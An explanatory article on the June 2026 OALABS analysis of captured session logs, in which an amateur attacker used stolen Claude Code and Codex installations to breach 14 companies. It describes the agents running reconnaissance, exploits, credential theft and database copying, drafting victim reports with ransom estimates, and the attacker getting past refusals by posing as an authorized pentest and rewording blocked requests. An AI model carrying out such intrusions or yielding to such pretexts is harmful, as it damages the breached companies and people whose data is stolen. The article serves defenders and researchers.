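# How an amateur used Claude and Codex agents to break into 14 companies: what the June 2026 report shows

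## The report and the logs it rests on

In June 2026 a group of malware researchers published an analysis of more than 1,000 recorded sessions from a hacked server. In them, an attacker with little apparent skill used AI coding agents to break into at least 14 companies. The attacker mostly typed short, vague instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's Codex did a small part.

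OALABS published its analysis, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, on 16 June. The sessions follow the usual course of a break-in. It starts with reconnaissance, finding out which systems a company exposes to the internet and what software they run. Next comes the search for a known vulnerability, a flaw that is already public, usually with a fix, but that some systems still have. An exploit is a program that uses such a flaw to get in. Copying data out is called exfiltration, and making money from the data or the access, for instance by extortion or sale, is called monetization. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave Claude only a rough directive and let it work out the rest.

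### Coding agents and the records they keep

A chatbot answers in text, leaving the user to act on the answer. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can also run commands and act on the results. Anthropic makes the same distinction, describing an agent as something that reads files, runs commands and makes changes while the user can watch, redirect it or step away.

Claude Code and Codex are agents for programmers. Each runs on the user's computer or on a server, typically in a terminal (the window where one types commands), and calls a model that its developer hosts. OpenAI's *Codex CLI* describes a program that can read, change and run code in the directory the user selects. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude can do anything the user could do from the command line. Claude is the model, and Claude Code is the program that gives it tools and sends it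 their results.

The agent works in a loop. In Anthropic's example, a user asks it to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. Each result goes back to the model and informs the next step, and a long job can take dozens of steps. Anthropic advises users to give Claude the goal and the context and let it choose which files to read and which commands to run.

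The same loop works for tasks other than fixing software, because an agent can also scan a server or download a database by running commands. An agent that can turn a one-line request about failing tests into six sensible steps can do something similar with a one-line request about a company's servers. This is a large part of why someone could get so far on vague instructions.

Claude Code also saves each message, tool use and result in a plain text file, called a session log, on the machine where it runs. It does this so that users can go back to an earlier point, resume a session later or branch off a second version of it. Codex keeps session logs too, and *Codex CLI Session Forensics* (Vaughan, 2026) shows programmers how to use them to reconstruct a run that went wrong. The logs accumulate, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) counted 379 megabytes of them from Claude Code on one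 computer.

Anyone who gets hold of the disk can read these files, though nobody designed them as evidence of crime.

### How OALABS got the logs

OALABS, also known as OpenAnalysis, specializes in taking malicious software apart to see how it works, and has released several free tools for malware analysts. Co-founder Sergei Frankoff has worked in security for over a decade and makes malware analysis tutorials for the group's YouTube channel, according to *Sergei Frankoff*, a profile from the NorthSec security conference. Co-founder Sean Wilson has a similar background in reverse engineering and responding to break-ins, according to a profile from BruCON, another security conference. The group came across this intrusion by luck.

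A friend of the researchers discovered that someone had hacked their server and was using it to launch attacks on others. The friend downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning up the server, noticed that Claude Code was running most of the attacks, and contacted OALABS.

Many staging hosts would have yielded far less, because an attacker can use a hacked server only to relay traffic and keep the tools and their records on another machine. This attacker put full copies of both agents on the server, including a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer, and ran them remotely. The logs therefore accumulated on a disk that belonged to someone else. Help Net Security classes this as a failure of operational security, the practice of not leaving traces, and it is the only reason the case is public in such detail.

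OALABS recovered the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, and what it calls the model's "internal monologue", the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. This text can help show how the model classified a request, but it is still model output and does not prove what led to the next step.

The logs also record ten policy violations, which are requests blocked for breaking the AI company's rules of use. A model can also refuse a request in its own reply, which the log does not necessarily mark as a violation. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, Codex refused several requests outright but had only one recorded violation. The violation count therefore understates how often the models refused requests.

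Besides the logs, the directory held many tools that the models had written for the attacker, along with files and records of the breaches. These included reports on the victims. According to Help Net Security, Claude drafted one for each successful target, explaining how the attacker had got in and estimating what the data might be worth. The format comes from legitimate red team exercises, in which an organization authorizes a simulated attack on itself to test its defenses and receives a written report at the end.

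OALABS had more than 1,000 sessions to review, too many to read easily one by one, so it had Claude build ASF Triage, a program that helps analysts work through session logs. The researchers noted the irony of using Claude for this. They used the program to put the sessions in chronological order, which let them work out how the stolen copy of Claude Code had changed hands. While building it, they also ran into several policy violations of their own, since a tool for studying an attacker's logs can look much like a tool for an attacker.

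### How good the evidence is

A hacked company usually has to reconstruct an intrusion from the traces left on its systems. It can often work out what the intruder took, but seldom what they typed or whether a person or a model chose each step.

The AI companies can see more, but they mostly publish summaries. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which, by its estimate, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per hacking campaign. Outsiders could not recompute those figures. The disclosure also left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Independent researchers disputed it for that reason, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) is again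 a set of case studies that the company selected.

A session log is probably the best source for working out what the human did and what the agent did. It records each prompt alongside everything the agent did in response, including failed attempts. If Claude wrote in a report that it had reached a database, an analyst can check the command and the raw reply to see whether it had.

For other questions the logs are weaker. They come from a single working directory and record only what passed through the agents in it, so they omit anything the attacker did by hand, on another computer or in an ordinary chat window. Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker sold the stolen data or took any funds, but an extortion email sent from a phone would not appear in them. The directory also held other stolen copies of Claude Code, packed into archives. The attacker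 evidently moved from one installation to another, and there may well be more logs on servers whose owners never looked for them.

The recovered files mix two people's work. The stolen installation still contained sessions from the developer who had owned it, and OALABS found that both the developer and the attacker had been using it. OALABS counts more than 1,000 "agent sessions" in one passage and more than 1,000 "attacker sessions" in another, so it is unclear whether the total includes the developer's sessions. This does not affect the evidence of the break-ins, but it does affect any rate, such as policy violations per session.

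The logs may also be incomplete for the period they cover. Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days unless the user changes the setting, according to Anthropic's documentation. The recovered logs went back to February, four months before the report, so this cleanup had clearly not removed everything, but it may have removed some files. Codex saves less than Claude Code. Vaughan (2026) found in *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* that by default Codex saves the essential parts of the conversation but omits some diagnostic events, and that when it stores command output, it truncates it at 10,000 bytes. It keeps a separate history file only if the user has that setting switched on, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Codex played a small role here, so the loss is probably minor, but statements about what Codex did are based on a less complete record than statements about Claude.

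OALABS sorted the logs with a tool that Claude wrote and chose which sessions to describe. It calls one of them "particularly illustrative", and readers have to trust its judgment of how typical the others are. In a note in the report, OALABS's Frankoff also argues against making models refuse more security work, partly from personal experience of wrongful blocks. That view is reasonable for a reverse engineer and gives no cause to doubt the facts, but it could affect which ones the report emphasizes.

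Agreement among several news articles does little to confirm the OALABS report because they all rely on it. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* credits Help Net Security, which relies on OALABS. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) also draws on the OALABS report.

The public probably has only OALABS's account and the excerpts it chose, so outsiders can't check the analysis against the full logs. *Mythos Buster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, says OALABS published "the full session logs" on 16 June, but this looks like a mistake. OALABS wrote that it had recovered the full logs, which doesn't mean it published them, and neither Help Net Security nor TechRadar mentions a release. There are also good reasons to withhold the logs, because Claude Code records whatever passes through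 its tools. In this case, that included the victims' passwords and data, as well as the private work of a developer who was also a victim.

Evidence of this kind is becoming more common. In August 2026 Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* drew on a large collection of prompt logs that malicious users had left on machines running Claude Code, Codex and similar programs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) called such material one of the clearest looks yet at how criminals use AI, and reported that it covers hackers of all skill levels. A collection like that can help show how typical this attacker was, which a single directory cannot establish. OALABS has the advantage of following one person's work closely over many sessions.

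### Which models the attacker used

OALABS identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and gpt-5.2-codex. At least one secondary summary says Opus 4.6, but the OALABS account deserves more weight because its researchers examined the logs, and flyingpenguin also gives 4.5. Both versions could be true, since the logs span months and a user can switch models mid-session, but OALABS attributes the Claude sessions to 4.5 without qualification.

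The models in the logs were not the best available when the report came out. OALABS put them at least one generation behind the frontier. By flyingpenguin's count, Opus 4.5 was three generations behind Opus 4.8, and OpenAI was already offering Codex users GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in May. The gap has grown since then, and as of December 2026 the two companies' strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The logs therefore show what an unskilled attacker could do with models that were already dated in June. The same prompts might produce different results today, because newer models may be better at the technical work and may also have different safeguards.

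## The attacker and the copied Claude installations

OALABS could tell from the file timestamps in the stolen copy of Claude Code that someone had used it for months before the break-in. Its session folders held old projects unrelated to hacking.

### From February to June

The original user, a software developer, ran Claude on a server at the hosting company Hetzner and used it for website design and other harmless projects. Many programmers work this way because an agent on a server can continue a long job after they close their laptops. But it also leaves the agent, its login and its records on a machine that is always connected to the internet.

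On 2 February 2026 the attacker broke into the developer's server, and on 16 February the attacker copied the entire Claude setup to a machine at Vultr, another hosting company. OALABS can date these events because Claude took part in the compromise and its session logs, which were included in the copied setup, recorded the activity.

The developer and the attacker presumably shared one machine for the two weeks before the copying. After that there were two copies of the installation, and the developer could have kept working with the original without noticing anything wrong.

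By June a copy was running on a server belonging to a friend of the OALABS researchers. The friend contacted them early that month. OALABS calls the friend's server "compromised" and the Vultr machine "attacker-controlled", which suggests they were different machines. If so, the installation had been on at least three servers in about four months.

The attacker also took installations from people other than the developer. According to Help Net Security, the archived copies in the directory suggest that the attacker routinely took over other people's agents. The archives don't show that the attacker ran every copy, but each presumably came from someone's computer or server, and some of those people may still not know their installation was taken. The figure of 14 breached companies probably leaves them out, since *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif,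 2026) lists "various personal servers" separately from the companies. The article also says that the hacker copied "their own instance of Claude" onto the hacked servers, but the instance belonged to someone else.

### What a copied installation contains

A copied Claude Code installation is valuable mainly for the login it contains, since anyone can download the program. When a user signs in, the service issues a token, a long string of characters that the program stores and sends with later requests in place of a password. On a server, the token is usually stored in a file, so someone who copies the whole installation gets the token too. They can then use the account until the token expires or someone cancels it.

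The copies in this case included tokens and full histories, according to HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, a repost of a Cyber Security News article. If the attacker kept using the developer's login, the attacks would have looked to Anthropic like the developer's requests. The developer would have paid for them or lost usage allowance, and a complaint about the account would have led first to the developer. Cleaning the hacked server would not have ended the attacker's access, because the copied token would still have worked from anywhere. VPNCentral advises companies to replace any keys and tokens that have appeared in prompts or in an agent's local files.

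The history can be valuable too, because a developer's sessions may contain source code, server addresses and the passwords to clients' websites, all in plain text.

But the history also exposed the attacker. Claude Code kept saving sessions in the copied installation, so the attacker's prompts were stored alongside the developer's old web projects. When the attacker moved the installation to another server, the earlier sessions moved with it. As a result, a directory from a server that its owner cleaned up in June contained records of events from February on other machines. If the attacker had installed Claude Code afresh on each server, the friend would have found only what happened on that one.

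HEAL Security and VPNCentral both report that the attacker repeatedly copied complete Claude installations to servers that the attacker did not fully control. The owner of such a server can find the files at any time, and in this case one owner found them.

### Did the attacker have servers of their own?

TechRadar reports that the attacker did not run the agents "on his own infrastructure", and Ahmed goes further, writing that the attacker never ran the tools on hardware "he himself owned". That is correct for the friend's server but too strong for the whole four months.

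OALABS describes the Vultr machine, which received the developer's installation in February, as attacker-controlled. Help Net Security mentions the attacker investigating a possible break-in on "one of his own hosts", and VPNCentral reports that he asked Codex about suspicious processes on his own infrastructure. The attacker apparently regarded some machines as his own, and the installation spent time on at least one machine under his control. Help Net Security writes that he chose a server belonging to someone else over infrastructure "he fully controlled", which is more careful wording than in the versions that followed.

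"Attacker-controlled" could still mean rented or hacked. Ahmed's sentence might be literally true, because a customer who rents a server doesn't own the hardware, but it would mislead most readers into thinking this person worked only from other people's machines.

Whether the attacker rented or hacked the Vultr server could matter to an investigation. A hosting company usually has a customer's payment details and the IP addresses they logged in from. Those records would be evidence of the attacker's identity, independent of the Claude logs, if the attacker rented the server, but would lead to another victim if the attacker hacked it.

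Ahmed supposes that the attacker used a hacked server to avoid being traced. That is the usual reason for using a staging host, and it's plausible here, but it doesn't fit well with what the attacker then typed into the agents.

### The evidence on identity

OALABS believes the attacker is a young man living in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. As evidence, the published accounts mention a CV, a home internet address and the hours when the attacker was active.

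Only the CV, which the attacker asked Claude to help edit, gives a full name. It lists a location, an education history and a LinkedIn profile too. HEAL Security reports that the logs also contained job applications. Help Net Security, TechRadar and Kashif describe the attacker without printing the name.

The accounts disagree about when this happened. Kashif puts the CV before the "hacking spree", but Uren (2026), in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writes that the attacker edited it on the compromised server. Uren's version is more likely, because editing the CV on one hacked server with an agent taken from another means the hacking had already begun.

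The timing also affects whose CV it could be. The developer had used the same installation, and a web developer might well ask Claude to improve a CV. Their sessions could be hard to tell apart during the two weeks in February when both people had access to one machine. A session on the friend's server is much easier to assign, because the attacker had long had the copy by then. OALABS attributes the CV to the attacker, and it was in a good position to judge because it had put the sessions in chronological order.

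Even so, people sometimes edit CVs that aren't their own. They help friends and relatives with job applications, and fraudsters apply for jobs under other people's names. The job applications make it more likely that the attacker was really looking for work, but they don't rule out either of these explanations.

The second piece of evidence emerged when the attacker, worried that one of their own hosts had been broken into, asked an agent to investigate. According to HEAL Security, the questions were about inbound connections, meaning connections from other computers to the host. During the exchange, the attacker confirmed a home IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The attacker was probably explaining that one of the connections was harmless, but the published accounts describe the exchange only briefly.

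This is good evidence of location. Someone who wants help finding an intruder has every reason to be truthful about which connections are legitimate, and little reason to plant a false clue for researchers who will look months later. An IP address normally reveals the internet provider and a rough area, often the right city, but not who was using the computer. Several people may share one home connection, and some providers put many customers behind a single address. An investigator needs the provider's records for that date and time to identify the subscriber.

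TechRadar writes that the address "showed" the attacker was in Addis Ababa. Help Net Security reports only that the researchers believe this, based on the address and other evidence.

The hours of activity add little evidence because flyingpenguin writes that they "mapped cleanly to Addis Ababa business hours" but gives no times. Ethiopia is three hours ahead of UTC all year, so a 09:00 to 17:00 working day there is 06:00 to 14:00 UTC.

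Even an exact match would not single out Addis Ababa, because the same hours would fit an office day in Nairobi, Istanbul, Moscow or Riyadh, which are in the same time zone.

The CV and the home address are more convincing together than separately, because a stranger whose CV the attacker found online would be unlikely to live in the same city. But a friend's or brother's CV would match just as well. There is therefore strong evidence that the attacker was in Addis Ababa and good evidence that the attacker is the person named in the CV, but the identification would need checking against a provider's or hosting company's records before anyone acted on it.

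### One attacker or several

The OALABS report describes one attacker throughout, although its title refers to "Hackers". Uren, who quotes the report at length, calls the case the work of "a single hacker", and Help Net Security describes one CV and one home address. The headlines of HEAL Security and VPNCentral also use "Hackers", and HEAL Security writes of the attackers' "real names" and "residential IP addresses". These plurals are probably just loose wording.

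The logs can't fully settle how many attackers there were, because they record what was typed but not who typed it. This installation is known to have had two users, the developer and the attacker, and a third person with the same access might not be obvious. The two-week gap in February could also mean that one person broke into the developer's server and another took over the installation. Nothing published points to such a handover, though, and the simpler explanation is that one attacker needed two weeks to decide what to do with the server.

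### No known arrest

No arrest, charge or police statement in the case appears to be public. Ahmed's article, published on 5 August, seven weeks after the OALABS report, mentions none. Police may still be investigating, since they often stay silent until they have arrested someone. An investigation would have to cross several borders, because the suspect appears to live in Ethiopia, Hetzner is a German company and Vultr is an American one.

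## What the attacker asked for and what the agents did

The attacker picked the targets, set the goals and typed short instructions, and Claude did nearly all of the hacking. OALABS found that in many cases a vague prompt was enough for Claude to research a target's exposed services, find a likely flaw, write the exploit, check that it had worked and collect the data. Codex did some background research and a few checks. No account that distinguishes between the two agents' work describes Codex breaking into a company.

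### An intrusion, stage by stage

The table below combines what Help Net Security, HEAL Security and VPNCentral report about the OALABS findings. None of the three describes a single company's break-in from start to finish, so the table is a composite. A real intrusion could skip a stage or go back to an earlier one.

| Stage | What the attacker supplied | What Claude did | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
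| Choosing a target | Domain names, ranges of internet addresses, or searches for exposed devices | Picked out the systems that looked interesting | A set of machines to examine |
| Reconnaissance | A short request such as "recon this" | Probed the machines and identified their software | A list of exposed services |
| Finding a known vulnerability | Little or nothing more | Researched public flaws and matched them to the software | One or more possible ways in |
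| Gaining access | A goal, and sometimes login details | Wrote and ran the exploit, then checked the result | Access to the system, or a failed attempt |
| Searching the system | An instruction to go further | Looked for passwords, keys, databases and financial records | An inventory of what the system held |
| Copying data | A server to receive the data | Copied files and whole databases | A copy under the attacker's control |
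| Writing the report | Unclear | Drafted a "PENTEST-REPORT" | A file on the break-in and the data |

HEAL Security reports that the attacker gave Claude domain names, ranges of IP addresses, and searches for exposed devices. A domain name usually points to one organization, but a range can cover hundreds of machines with many different owners, and a search can return thousands of devices. With a range or a search, the attacker chose where to look rather than a particular company, and Claude's judgment of which services were interesting helped determine who became a victim. Some of the 14 companies may have been breached mainly because they had an outdated server in one of those ranges or search results.

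Reconnaissance relies on servers accepting connections from unknown computers. Many websites, mail systems and remote login services reveal what software they run when another computer connects. Claude made these connections with ordinary command-line programs. The commands are simple, but the output can be long, and often only a line or two matters. In these sessions Claude could pick out the lines an experienced tester would look at, so the attacker may not have needed to read the output at all.

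Claude then looked for known vulnerabilities in the software it had identified. Help Net Security writes that the attacker used it to build exploits "based on discovered vulnerabilities". These flaws were already public, according to HEAL Security and VPNCentral, and OALABS headed this part of its report "N-Day Exploit Development". An n-day is a flaw that has been public for some number of days, unlike a zero-day, which the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Some of the flaws that HEAL Security lists had had fixes since 2022. None of the accounts credits Claude with finding a zero-day.

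It is harder to judge how much work the exploits took. Code for well-known flaws is often already online, so "writing" an exploit can mean anything from adapting someone else's program to building one from a description of the flaw. It is unclear from the press accounts which of these Claude did. Either approach involves fitting the program to the target, running it, reading the error message and trying again. A coding agent does much the same when it fixes a failing test, and checking whether an exploit gives access is about as easy as checking whether a test passes.

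Some of the break-ins may not have needed an exploit. VPNCentral lists credentials among the things the attacker supplied, and someone with a working password can just log in. The attacker might have bought or guessed these passwords, or copied them from an earlier session in which Claude had found them.

Once Claude confirmed that it had access, the attacker pushed it to go further, according to HEAL Security. Claude collected passwords and API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to one another. It also listed the contents of databases, profiled users, examined the addresses administrators connected from and mapped routes to other systems. With stolen passwords and keys, an attacker can get from a single unpatched server into a company's cloud accounts, even if everything in those accounts is up to date.

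Claude also copied entire production databases, the live ones a business runs on, to a server the attacker controlled. The attacker didn't need to understand a company's systems well enough to pick out the most valuable records, because they could take everything first and ask Claude afterwards what it was.

### The "PENTEST-REPORT" files

Claude wrote a report on each target that was breached, in a file called "PENTEST-REPORT". "Pentest" is short for "penetration test", an authorized attempt to break into a system. The client of a genuine test reads the report to learn what to fix, but here only the intruder read it.

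Besides the way in, the files covered the sensitive data on the system and the credentials Claude had found, according to HEAL Security. They could also include notes on how to make money from the break-in, though accounts differ on how often they did. Help Net Security says the report on each successful target included dollar estimates, while VPNCentral writes that the reports covered value "in some cases".

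The reports may have been the most useful thing Claude produced for this attacker. An intrusion generates a lot of command output, which is of little use to someone who can't follow the technical steps. A report explains what happened and what could be stolen.

A report could also be used to brief the agent in a later session. A new Claude Code session does not normally include earlier conversations, so an attacker who returned to a company a week later would have to tell the agent again what it had found. A file containing the way in and the passwords would do that. None of the accounts describes the attacker using the files this way, but VPNCentral lists "report review" among Codex's tasks. If those were the reports on victims, Codex was given at least some of Claude's work.

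It's unclear whose idea the reports were. The attacker may have asked for each one or given a standing instruction, or Claude may have produced them unasked, as the normal last step of the security test the attacker claimed to be running. The fixed file name fits any of these explanations.

OALABS describes the attacker asking, in at least one session, for help estimating what the stolen information might bring in ransom. Such an estimate isn't a routine part of writing up a security test. It would be more troubling if Claude had added one unprompted, because it would then have contributed more of the criminal side by itself.

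### Short prompts and longer ones

The prompts the press quotes are only a few words long. HEAL Security gives "recon this host" as an example, and Kashif and Ahmed both mention typos. The typos made little difference, because a language model can usually work out the intended word from context. They are also weak evidence that the attacker lacked skill, since skilled programmers type carelessly to agents too, and English may not be the attacker's first language.

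Two words could start competent reconnaissance partly because Claude also had context from earlier in the conversation. A model processes each prompt together with the preceding conversation, which can include the target, the results of previous commands and any role the user has assigned. HEAL Security reports that the attacker first presented the work as legitimate testing and only then supplied targets. A short prompt looks more impressive when an article quotes it without that background.

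Breaking into a company also suits vague instructions. It usually follows a standard order, which textbooks, courses and published test reports describe at length, so a model trained on them can supply the missing steps. Access to a server is also a definite goal, and the agent can check whether it has reached it. A request for a website, by contrast, leaves hundreds of choices open, and the person who made it has to look at the result to know whether it is right.

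Not every prompt was so brief. HEAL Security quotes one in which the attacker covered several targets at once, approved all commands in advance and told Claude not to stop for permission. That prompt was still vague about method. OALABS writes that the prompts were vague and low-skill "in many cases", so others may have been more detailed.

The attacker may also have used AI to write some of the input. According to HEAL Security, he often supported his requests with AI-written engagement documents, which in a genuine test record what the client has authorized and which systems the testers may touch. Such polished documents would look very different from misspelled one-line prompts.

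HEAL Security mentions AI authorship only for the documents and doesn't identify the AI, which could have been Claude in a different session. It's plausible that an AI also wrote some of the prompts, because someone who asks Claude to improve a CV might well ask a chatbot to improve a prompt. If the attacker did this in a browser, the recovered logs would contain only the finished text he pasted in.

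If so, the attacker did less than it appears from the logs, because a model wrote some of the input recorded as human. The longer and better-written prompts would also be poor evidence of what the attacker knew.

### What Codex did

OALABS writes that the attacker used Codex "to a limited extent". According to press accounts, he asked it how criminals sell access to hacked companies and about access brokers, who trade in such access. He also had it review reports and look into suspicious activity on his own machines.

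Codex's part was small but not entirely harmless. Checking one's own server for intruders is ordinary defensive work. Research into criminal markets is more ambiguous. Security analysts and journalists also study access brokers, but this attacker had access to sell.

Headlines that name the two agents equally are misleading. TechRadar describes "the AI Agents" as doing "all the legwork", and Kashif's headline refers to "Claude And OpenAI Agents", although the article describes Claude as "providing all the code". *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*, an article from the news site it-daily, pairs the agents in its headline and doesn't distinguish between them in its text either, stating that "the agents" autonomously handled reconnaissance, malware development and data theft.

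The attacker used both Claude and Codex, so the title of the OALABS report is literally accurate in naming them together. But Claude carried out the break-ins that the accounts describe, while Codex played a minor supporting role. Headlines repeat the title's pairing, and a reader who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that the two products had failed to the same degree.

There is no precise figure for the split between Claude and Codex. OALABS gives only a combined total of more than 1,000 sessions, so "nearly all" is based on its reading of the logs. Help Net Security similarly writes that "almost all hacking activity" went through Claude.

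It is also unclear why the attacker used Claude more than Codex. HEAL Security reports that Codex refused direct hacking tasks more often than Claude did, which could have pushed him towards Claude. But he had also been collecting other people's Claude installations, and may have used Claude more because he had more access to it. Either explanation is consistent with the small number of Codex sessions.

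### How autonomous Claude was

teiss' *Claude attacks expose rise of autonomous hacking* uses the word "autonomous" in its headline, but its text makes a smaller claim, that agents can carry out "parts of an attack chain with minimal human input". Help Net Security writes that the attacker issued vague directives and let Claude carry them out autonomously. That wording is closer to the evidence, because it applies the word to individual requests and leaves the campaign as a whole to the attacker.

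Claude often worked through a request alone, so the attacker did not have to know the next step. When told to "recon this", Claude could decide which services to examine, run the commands, interpret the replies and try something else if the first attempt failed.

The attacker decided which organizations or parts of the internet to target, and he told Claude to continue once it had access. When Claude blocked a request, he rephrased it and tried again. He also decided what to do with the stolen data. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude opened a session, looked for a victim or set out to make money without being told to.

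Kashif puts "hacker" in quotation marks because "the AI agents did all the hacking without much user input". Claude does appear to have done most of the technical steps, but the attacker's few instructions made that work a crime. Without them, the same program would have kept building websites for the developer.

The amateur coordinated more of the work manually than the attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, those attackers used a framework that tracked the state of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from several sessions. The framework adapted each new request to Claude based on what earlier ones had found, and people supervised.

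No account of the OALABS case describes software like that. The attacker typed each new request, and relied on memory or a file on the disk to carry information from one session to the next. In this respect the amateur's operation was less autonomous than the earlier one, though both relied on Claude for the technical work.

Permissions also affect how much an agent can do on its own. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs commands that could change something, which gives the user a chance to stop it and keeps them at least nominally involved. This attacker told Claude not to ask. That instruction can discourage a model from pausing with questions, but the program's own permission checks depend on its settings, and the press accounts don't describe the settings he used. He may have approved each request himself or left Claude to work for an hour at a time.

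*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue of reported cyberattacks that involved AI, classes attacks by how much the AI did on its own, which helps place this case. As of 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks: 25 that the AI ran on its own, 67 that were semi-autonomous and 197 in which the AI assisted a human. The last group is very broad and includes voice clones and fake video calls as well as hacking.

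This case seems to fit best in the semi-autonomous group. Claude went far beyond assisting by running the attacks on live systems, but it depended on the attacker for targets and for direction between tasks. The two most autonomous groups grew from 13 of the catalogue's 80 cases in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026, up to mid-November. The catalogue counts only published reports, so some of that rise may reflect what researchers and journalists chose to write up.

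### What nobody has counted

The press accounts leave out a few figures that would show more exactly how much the human contributed, including how long each intrusion took. VPNCentral warns of a shorter gap between the discovery of a flaw and an attempt to exploit it, and HEAL Security advises defenders to watch for "rapid exploit generation", but neither says how long the attacker took to break into any of the 14 companies.

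The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) gives a time for a different case, in which a financially motivated attacker used a system of several agents. The speeds of the two cases aren't comparable, because stealing many credentials is a different job from breaking into a company and copying its databases. OALABS included an appendix titled "Post Compromise Timeline", so the researchers could probably work out how long at least some of the intrusions took.

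Even a start and end time wouldn't be enough to tell how fast the agent was. In a two-day intrusion, Claude might have worked for twenty minutes and then waited until the attacker came back. An analyst would have to separate the time it spent running commands from the time it spent waiting for a prompt.

Failed attempts are also missing. Claude wrote reports on successful targets, so we can't tell from them how many other organizations it probed without getting in. Breaching 14 of 20 targets would suggest a very capable agent, while breaching 14 of 2,000 might suggest a persistent one that eventually found some badly maintained servers. The press accounts are consistent with either, and the attacker used address ranges, so there were quite possibly many targets.

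Failures within the successful intrusions would be just as informative. An exploit that works on the first attempt is a different achievement from one that works on the fifteenth, after the attacker has told Claude to keep trying. The logs preserve the commands and their results, so they should include the failed attempts, but the press accounts mostly describe what worked.

The accounts also don't give the number of times the attacker stepped in. Anthropic published such an estimate for the espionage campaign, and someone with the OALABS logs could make one by counting the attacker's prompts and comparing them with the commands Claude ran. The count would be imperfect, since a prompt that names a new target would count the same as one that only tells Claude to carry on, but it would be more informative than the phrase "without much user input".

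The total number of sessions gives only a rough idea of how often the attacker came back to the keyboard. More than 1,000 sessions for 14 breached companies is over 70 per company, but the total also covers failed targets, the CV and the Codex research, and it may include the developer's old web projects. Agents can also start helper sessions of their own, and it's not clear whether OALABS counted those separately.

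## What the safeguards blocked and what they let through

### Ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions

OALABS found nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex in the logs of more than 1,000 sessions, or at most about one violation per 100 sessions.

This rate is a weak measure of how well the safeguards worked. The total may include the developer's harmless sessions, and if half the sessions were the developer's, the attacker's rate would be closer to two per 100. Some of the attacker's own sessions, such as the one about the CV, contained nothing to block. One session might also hold a single prompt and another several dozen, so the share of prompts blocked was probably well below one in 100. Nobody has published a count of prompts.

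The violation counts, nine for Claude and one for Codex, don't show which company's safeguards were stricter, because Claude did nearly all of the hacking. If Codex accounted for 50 of 1,000 sessions, for example, its violation rate would be about twice Claude's.

Which events are logged as violations also matters. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces the notice Claude Code displayed after a block of this kind. The notice cited Anthropic's usage policy and linked to a form for people with a professional reason to ask. An ordinary refusal carries no such notice, so an analyst has to read the session to find it.

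VPNCentral reports that Codex refused to scan a live target without authorization, navigate the dark web, or print an API key. Those three refusals outnumber its one recorded violation, but Ahmed gives the violation counts as the number of times the tools "balked at certain requests." Nobody has published a count of Claude's refusals.

### Which requests the safeguards stopped

Most of the violations came late in the attacks. According to Help Net Security, both agents recorded most of theirs when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, and they often correctly identified that this was unlikely to be part of a legitimate test. At most four of the ten violations came from everything else, including the reconnaissance, the exploits, the collection of passwords and the copying of databases at 14 companies.

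By that stage the companies had already lost their data, so a block could protect them only from what the attacker might do next. Many blocks failed to do even that, because the attacker reworded his requests and eventually got a list of ways to profit. OALABS reports that in one session Claude ranked several victims by projected ransom value in a report titled "Goldmine".

Cisco Talos describes a similar delay in another attacker's logs. A user with little understanding of programming asked a model for a tool that floods a service with traffic, supposedly to test a home network, and the model supplied it. When later prompts suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, the model began to object, repeatedly and with increasing firmness, but the user already had the basic tool.

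At least one refusal in the OALABS case held. Kashif reports that the attacker tried to steal data from the digital accounts of a person and their family, and that Claude refused to help because authorized exercises don't target specific people. The attacker kept trying but failed.

The requests that Claude and Codex stopped didn't fit the attacker's story. A company can permit an attack on its own systems but not on the private accounts of someone's relatives, and it has no reason to want its data sold. Claude could therefore detect the mismatch without knowing who the attacker was. Earlier requests, such as those to scan a server or test a flaw, fitted the story well.

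flyingpenguin writes that rewording a blocked request "worked every time", and Uren similarly writes that it worked for all of the attacker's queries. Both statements appear to be too strong. Kashif gives a specific exception, and Help Net Security says only that the attacker got around the blocks "in most cases". The mistake may come from a sentence in which OALABS explains what the attacker did after a violation, which is easy to read as meaning that it always worked.

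Still, the two writers are nearly right, since the published accounts describe only one request that the attacker never got Claude to carry out. It's unclear whether he ever persuaded Codex to do what it had refused. He may not have needed to, because Claude would scan live targets for him.

### Why a model can't check permission

The attacker presented the work as an authorized red team exercise. Other attackers have made similar claims. The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, according to Fortune (2025). Ahmed mentions a case from earlier in 2026 in which attackers claimed to be looking for a bug bounty (a reward companies pay for reports of flaws) and stole data from the Mexican government.

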